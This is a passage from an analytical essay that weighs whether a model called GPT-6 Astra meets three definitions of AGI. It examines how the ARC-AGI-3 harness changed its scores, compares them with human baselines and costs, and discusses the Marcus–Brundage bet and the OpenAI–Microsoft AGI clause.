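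Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and what they use it for, and a system can have an ability that few firms use.

Much of this evidence also dates from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show what newer models do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but METR's 16-hour result from May 2026 counts against that, at least for software. Someone would have to repeat the study of news sources with a current model to find out whether its findings have gone out of date as quickly.

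### Astra's two scores

Under the procedure, a judge names the exact system because the software around a model can change its score enormously. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tests a model by connecting it to the games through a harness, a program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves.

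ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to keep information for later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a long game.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
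|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra, with the adapter and no extra reasoning, beat its own best result on the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in the outlet's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times as high.

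OpenAI had complained about the official harness before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

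The choice of harness depends on what is being judged. Someone judging a product can reasonably include the memory features its users get, as long as they name those features in the verdict. People also remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions human players had. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the Standard harness. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness, and 62.7 per cent is well short of that.

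In another test, Astra could write and run its own code. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What the human players did

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. Because this leaves out everyone who failed the level, it is a stricter standard than a typical tester's performance. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

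ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but as with ARC-AGI-2, that isn't the average person's score. Staff at OpenAI estimate from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. Astra's 62.7 per cent may therefore already be better than average, though it comes from a different set of games.

On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the model's ARC-AGI-3 result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only the benchmark. ARC Prize had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated after testing Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher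 Toby Walsh says that the games measure the ability to reason about new problems and adapt efficiently, which is only one part of AGI. He doubts that a single test will ever measure all of it.

### Marcus's objection to Huang

Huang's entire announcement on 6 September was "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus is right that the post gives no basis for judging the claim, because without a definition there are no criteria to check. Huang also has a commercial interest in the answer. He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

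Marcus doesn't deny that Astra is an improvement. In the physics forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his first reaction, that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". But Marcus objects to the label. Diario TI reports his estimate that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria in his bet with Brundage.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because some of the ten tasks seem to require superintelligence. The terms of the bet partly support this, since Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two essays by Marcus that proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence "on par with leading humans". A system could fail at tasks that only leading humans can do and still match a well-educated adult, which is the standard in the definition Marcus co-authored with Hendrycks and colleagues. His estimate is therefore good evidence about the more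 demanding standard he set in the bet, but not about every definition of AGI.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports another way to check the optimists' claims. Economists say that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, the effect should appear in real interest rates (rates after inflation). The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. This tests what investors expect, so it can't show whether Astra meets a definition that doesn't mention growth.

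### A verdict on Astra

The table applies three definitions to Astra as it stood in September 2026. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems" that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

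| Definition | Clause | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Acquires skills | Met | Learned unfamiliar games without instructions (September 2026) |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can | Unknown | The games cover a narrow range of skills |
| ARC Prize | As efficiently, in actions | Met on most levels of these games | Beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, with the adapter (September 2026) |
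| ARC Prize | As efficiently, in money | Not met for these games | $18,817 for the best run, against about $13 to $18 a game for people |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Proficiency in mathematics | Met | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is far harder than school mathematics (September 2026) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Proficiency in storing long-term memories | Unknown | GPT-5 scored zero in 2025; Astra has no published score |
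| Hendrycks and colleagues | Versatility across all ten domains | Unknown | As above |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous | Unknown | The charter sets no threshold |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans | Met on some tests | ARC-AGI-3, in actions (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's charter | At most economically valuable work | Unknown | Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath samples paid jobs |

ARC Prize paid people $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. A completed game therefore cost $17.78. At that price, Astra's run would meet the mark for money, which is to be as cheap as people, only if the set held more than 1,000 games, and the public set has 25. ARC Prize adds that most of the human fee pays for time and willingness. If the fee covered only the electricity equivalent of the energy a brain uses, a person would cost less than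 a tenth of a cent per game.

Astra doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition if efficiency includes money, because the word "any" makes one counterexample enough. If efficiency means actions alone, a strict reader would still object that Astra didn't beat the median player on 4 per cent of levels. A more lenient reader would count the efficiency clause as met but leave the overall verdict open, since success at these games can't show that Astra could learn every other skill.

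It is also unclear whether Astra meets the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, but one evaluation could settle the question. If Astra still can't store memories from one day to the next, it fails regardless of its other scores. Testing a system against OpenAI's definition would take more work. An evaluator could use a representative sample of jobs, but someone would first have to choose the jobs and decide what "most" means. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition impossible to assess because an evaluator would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks, but that seems too pessimistic, since a sample could be enough.

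### Who decides when money depends on the answer

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Leaving the decision to users works for a matter of opinion, but it would not work for a contract.

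OpenAI has had such a contract with Microsoft, one of its main investors. The contract originally let OpenAI's own board decide whether it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed it, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in either case.

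These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, so neither could judge neutrally. The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress, so a verdict on AGI no longer affects the payments. It is less clear whether the panel still helps decide Microsoft's access to research. There seems to be no public record of the panel considering Astra, and Brockman presented his view as a personal belief.

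Marcus and Brundage also leave the decision to a panel of judges. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of the ten tasks on their list, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. The list gives their judges more guidance than OpenAI's charter would. Experts applying the charter would need to decide which jobs to count, what share of them is "most", and how much human supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have. If they published those decisions before testing a system, neither company could wait for the results and then argue for the interpretation that suited it.
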